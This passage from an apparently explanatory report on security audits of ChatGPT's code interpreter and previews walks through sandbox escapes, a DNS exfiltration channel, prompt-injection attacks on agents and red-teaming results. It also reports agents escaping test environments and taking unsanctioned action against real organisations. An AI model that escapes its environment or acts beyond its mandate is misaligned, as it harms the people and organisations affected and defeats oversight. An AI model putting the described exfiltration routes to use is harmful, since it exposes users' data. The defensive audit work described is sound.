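OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September that it had removed the popup permissions. Check Point retested the attack and confirmed it no longer worked, according to Duggan (2026), in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*. The retest is better evidence than a vendor's announcement alone, but it covers only the technique Check Point had reported. The report describes no real attacks and does not establish when the unsafe permissions first appeared, so they could have been in place for up to about seven months.

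### Testing features alone and together

Less than a month after that repair, Parameter found another way to escape the preview. The first repair had removed a permission that Parameter's attack did not need. A retest can therefore confirm that a particular flaw is gone but show little about the rest of the component.

Parameter's finding is a good argument for testing features together. The preview could not read the main page by itself, and a test of the graph alone would not have included a hostile preview sending it messages. But testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Twenty features make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and groups of three matter because Parameter's attack became a serious threat only when the researchers added a third feature, sharing.

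Testers can reduce this work by checking each boundary against a general rule. A reviewer who checked whether everything on the main page verified the sender of its messages could have found the library's mistake without considering graphs and previews together. But it is hard to know everything that is on the page, because the library came with the graph and brought its own message handling. Combined tests still help testers work out how serious such a mistake is.

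A tester who confirmed that each feature on Lockdown Mode's published list was off would have missed the preview Check Point reported. A better test would try to get harmless marked data out of a locked conversation by any available route, then check whether it reached an outside server. The tester would need to repeat this in both the browser and the desktop app, because the flaw required a click in one but not the other.

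### What this means for the code interpreter

Reports of both flaws describe an escape from ChatGPT's "sandbox", which readers could mistake for the code interpreter's container. The reports mean the browser frame around a preview, which runs on the user's own device. OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT* treats previewing content and running Python as separate actions, although a code block can offer either. Neither attack broke out of the container, and a stronger one would not have stopped them.

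The flaws still matter to people who use the interpreter. A user who uploads a customer list may see the results in the same conversation as a preview, and Goyal says an attacker could read files as well as private chats. A hostile instruction in a spreadsheet might also get the model to copy the interpreter's results into a preview. Neither research team demonstrated that attack, but it would need only features that ChatGPT already combines.

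Lockdown Mode leaves the interpreter available for uploaded files, and disabling web access elsewhere in ChatGPT does not fix gaps in the container's own network rules. One such gap was a DNS channel that OpenAI finished closing a week after it announced the mode.

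## What a systematic audit would need to cover

None of the evaluations described so far covers every part of a product like ChatGPT. Most cover one or two parts, and even together they miss some parts where real leaks have occurred.

### What the published evaluations cover

The table below compares the main evaluations from earlier sections, plus one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes CAISI's tests with AgentDojo, an open-source simulation of workplaces and services such as banking and travel. The testers hid instructions in material that an agent would read and checked whether the agent carried them out. They also added attacks to AgentDojo, including one that tried to make the agent download and run a stranger's program, and the new attacks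 often worked.

"Partly" means that the researchers tested only some of that part or used a stand-in for it.

| Evaluation | Model | Untrusted input | Container | Egress | Shared services | Plugins | Display page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues; Wan and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Chua | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| *CIBER* | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
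| CAISI | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Rabin and colleagues | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Andronchik and Lokhmakov | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Eykholt and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Iqbal and colleagues | No | Partly | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |

The IBM tests by Eykholt and colleagues covered the most parts and were the only ones in the table to examine a service shared between customers. But the team did not name the products, so customers can't use the results to choose one. None of the tests in the table examined the display page. Most of what we know about that page and about ChatGPT's shared package service comes from reports of individual flaws.

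Few of the tests used a chat product the way its customers do. Iqbal et al. and Wang et al. used ChatGPT itself, but most other researchers used a model's API, an open-source interpreter or their own servers.

### Which tests would have caught the March 2026 leak

The DNS leak that Check Point Research reported in March 2026 is a useful test case because it bypassed ChatGPT's more obvious defences, including the block on ordinary connections and the approval prompts for Actions.

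A refusal test would probably have missed the leak. Even a prompt asking for this exact leak would have shown only that the model would attempt it.

*CIBER* might have scored the leak as a failed attempt, because most of its checks look for changes inside the container and a DNS lookup causes none. Tests for container escapes would have missed the leak too, since the code never had to reach the host machine.

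SandboxEval, a test suite by Rabin and colleagues, comes closest. Its eight tests of outside communication include a DNS query, and a plain query would probably have succeeded in ChatGPT's container at the time. However, they inferred some results from safer checks. For example, they reasoned that a web request will probably fail if the network is blocked. A tester who reasoned the same way about DNS would have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT's container blocked DNS queries.

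SandboxEval also marks a test as "Denied" when the code does not return the expected result. But a DNS lookup can deliver data to an attacker even if no useful answer comes back. BeyondTrust found that a lookup that appeared to fail in Amazon's sandbox had reached BeyondTrust's server.

In Check Point's demonstration, a malicious custom GPT harvested data through the container. The plugin study by Iqbal and colleagues would have identified the attacker, because it listed data harvesting by plugin makers as a risk. It would probably have missed the route, because the researchers looked for ways to harvest data in plugin manifests and interface descriptions.

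A check of every outgoing route on the live product would have found the problem. The tester would put a harmless marked phrase into a conversation, try to send it out by each route, and monitor their own server for both connections and DNS lookups. OpenAI found the problem internally and Check Point found it from outside, so neither internal nor external access was essential to finding it.

The same check would have missed the leak through ChatGPT's package service, because that data went from one account to another inside OpenAI's systems. To catch it, the tester would also have had to use a second account to look for the phrase.

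### What an audit should include

An audit has to state what it assumes an attacker can do. *CIBER* does this well. It assumes an attacker who knows which tools the interpreter has and roughly how its prompts are laid out, and who can watch the replies and adjust, but who cannot see the model's weights. Stating the assumptions lets a reader who is worried only about malicious spreadsheets set aside the attacks that require editing the system prompt.

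The auditor should also say exactly which product they tested, since ChatGPT's ordinary chats and ChatGPT Work have different network rules.

The auditor should look for effects wherever they might appear, including the container, an outside server, a second account and any connected app. *CIBER* reverses the damage after each successful attack and removes the container after every 30 cases. Auditors of products that keep files between sessions need a similar routine because a leftover file could change the result of a later test.

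An audit would need to test isolation between sessions as well as between accounts. Rabin and colleagues cite research by Wu and colleagues, who found the same overlap between sessions in OpenAI's sandbox that a ChatGPT user had complained about in 2023.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) provides good evidence that an audit should test features in combination. In July 2025, CAISI's team found two conventional software flaws in ChatGPT agent. The team at first thought the product's other defences made both flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a prompt injection, and the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the agent's computer for that session and impersonated the user on any website where they were logged in.

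An audit team needs people with experience in both conventional security testing and prompt testing. A conventional security tester might have dismissed the flaws, which OpenAI fixed within one business day, and a tester who worked only on prompts might never have found them.

An audit should also check whether the product misleads users about where their data goes. According to Check Point Research, OpenAI described the container as unable to make direct outbound network requests. That may have been literally accurate, but many users would take it to mean that their data could not get out. An auditor can ask the product whether any data has left, as Check Point's researchers did, and compare its answer with the receiving server's records. The auditor should also check approval prompts against those records, since the prompt for an Action displays the data and its destination.

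After every repair, an auditor should try new variants of the attack as well as the original. CAISI's experiments on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, illustrate why. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on one set of tasks and tried them on another, where the best succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three simulated settings for which the team had not written them. The percentages are weak evidence about current versions of Claude, but they show how misleading a fixed set of old attacks can be. An auditor should also repeat the main checks whenever the container or its network rules change.

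### How many attempts are enough

Suppose a tester tries an attack 30 times and it never works. If the true success rate were 10%, the chance of 30 failures would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. This is fairly good evidence that the rate is below 10%, but it doesn't rule out 5%, since 30 attempts at that rate would all fail about 21% of the time.

If all *n* attempts fail, the highest success rate *p* compatible with that result at 95% confidence is given by (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*.

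| Attempts, all unsuccessful | True success rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

In *CIBER*, none of the 750 plain-language attacks using planted instructions succeeded against one of the small models. That puts the average success rate across all 25 scenarios at no more than about 0.4%. But each scenario had only 30 tests, so the rate for any one of them, such as deleting files, could still be as high as about 10%.

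The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but real ones often are not. CAISI tried five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost always have produced a success. Some cases must have been much harder than others, so an auditor should report each task separately. Reporting them separately also keeps a harmless email from counting as much as the theft of someone's files.

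Even thousands of attempts reveal little if the attacks are poor. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in red-teaming, which means attacking a system with permission in order to find its weaknesses. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model. If the true success rate of attacks on one of those models were 0.5%, a test of 30 attempts would have found no successful attack 86% of the time.

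These calculations apply mainly to the model, whose behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. A network rule that permits DNS lookups will normally permit them every time, so a tester who thinks of the right route needs only one attempt. An audit should therefore reserve repeated trials for prompt injection and use the time saved on network rules to look for more routes. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks may fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. An audit report could improve on them by adding one sentence that gives the number of attempts and the range of plausible rates.

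### What official guidance offers

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, publishes a list of ten main risks for applications built on language models. The 2025 edition includes prompt injection, improper handling of the model's output, and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more power than its task needs. The list helps an auditor notice an obvious omission, but it describes kinds of risk, so two auditors could follow it and run quite different tests.

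The US government published more specific advice in October 2026, after models from several companies had escaped from test environments and attacked real organisations. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency (CISA), sets out ten voluntary practices. The agencies recommend limiting network access to a strict allowlist and routing permitted traffic through a monitored gateway. They also advise companies to map unauthorised communication channels across internal and external systems. Following that advice could have exposed both the DNS leak and the leak through ChatGPT's package service.

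However, the agencies wrote mainly for companies that train and evaluate powerful agents, and say only that the practices "may also apply" to companies that deploy them. They also define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. Under this definition, a prompt injection counts as an instruction. If hidden text made an assistant steal a user's email, the theft would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident but not normally a control incident. A provider that prepared only for control incidents could therefore neglect prompt injection, the attack that has caused chat products the most trouble.

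On 9 November, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) announced a draft taxonomy of attacks and defences, with a new index of attacks on agents. NIST is taking comments until 18 December and expects the taxonomy to inform later standards. Shared terms would make audits easier to compare, because security firms use "sandbox escape" for anything from a browser popup to control of a host machine.

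Guidance on how to run the tests is less developed. CAISI wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July that excludes red-teaming and evaluations of agents, both of which an audit of a code interpreter needs. The exclusion is reasonable, since the network notes that agents raise extra problems such as sandbox configuration, but auditors have to look elsewhere for help.

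CAISI (2026) asked the public in January how to measure and improve the security of AI agents. NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative also covers testing and assurance. The law firm Pillsbury thinks this initiative may lead to frameworks that influence what organisations require from their suppliers. Such requirements could have more effect than voluntary advice, because a large customer can refuse to buy a product that hasn't been audited.

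### What providers disclose about outside testing

OpenAI's 2025 account describes in unusual detail what outside testers could see. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent, which helped its team understand the design, and later attacked the released version. The UK AI Security Institute had deeper access to test the safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it prototypes of those safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also disabled its system for banning accounts and let the testers switch off selected defences.

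The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some about product settings that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. Switching off one defence at a time would also suit a code interpreter, because if the model refuses to run an attack, the tester never learns whether the network rules would have stopped it.

Anthropic has disclosed similar work. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the US and UK institutes attacked several versions of the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found prompt injections, universal jailbreaks and other problems, and Anthropic changed the filters' architecture in response.

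These disclosures are good evidence that outside testing leads to repairs, but they are not an audit of a code interpreter. OpenAI's account describes no outside test of the ordinary ChatGPT container, its network rules or the separation between customers. The Anthropic work that Burges Salmon summarises was about filters. The companies also took part voluntarily.

Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that critics say Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research. The critics would prefer established security firms. They have a point about testing the container and network, but CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent also required AI expertise. Whoever does the work, a published audit should give the product version, the dates, the testers' access,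 the number of failed attacks, and any problems the provider has not fixed.

### Speed, cost, law and secrecy

Chat products change so quickly that an audit could be out of date by the time it is published. A yearly inspection would suit ChatGPT poorly because its container has changed with little notice. OpenAI concluded from its work with the two institutes that ongoing collaborations can yield more than one-off evaluations before a release.

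Providers could run the simpler checks automatically with every update, especially those for outgoing routes and separation between accounts. With little effort, they could also publish a version number for the container and its network rules, so that outsiders would know when an old result no longer applied.

Cost is a reasonable objection to testing every combination of models, attacks and settings. *Incalmo* (2025), a study of automated attacks on computer networks, estimated that its full set of 18,000 trials would cost $270,000 and take 937 days, or $15 and 75 minutes per trial if run one at a time. The researchers ran a smaller selection. Most tests of a chat product should be much shorter, and a company can run many at once, but a university group could still struggle to pay for thousands of repetitions. It makes sense to test the network rules first, since one successful lookup can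 be enough to reveal a gap, and then repeat the injection attacks that could do the most harm.

AI can reduce the cost further. CAISI used ChatGPT agent to help find the flaws in ChatGPT agent. But the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations." NIST, NSA and CISA recommend red-teaming with both humans and AI, but using AI only where actions outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems.

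Independent testers also face legal risk. In Britain and the United States, entering a computer system without permission can be a crime even if the intruder means well. OpenAI can authorise attacks on its own systems, but not on those of every company that runs a ChatGPT app. Testers can avoid much of the risk by using two accounts of their own, a plugin they wrote, invented data and their own receiving server. This setup would have been enough to reproduce most of the leaks described in earlier sections. It would not show what another company's app does with data on that company's server, so an auditor would need the company's permission to examine that.

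Publishing a working attack can help criminals even after the vendor has fixed the original product. In the red-teaming contest, attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones. An attack that OpenAI has blocked might therefore still work against a smaller company's assistant.

The contest's organisers gave each company the attacks on its own models and shared the full dataset with the US and UK institutes. They publicly released 95 attacks on Qwen, an open model, after checking that none worked on the closed models. Outsiders can't fully check results when most of the data is secret, but they can still use a report that gives the boundary that failed, the data exposed, the versions affected and the date of the repair. The remaining details can go to the provider and to an independent body that can repeat the test.
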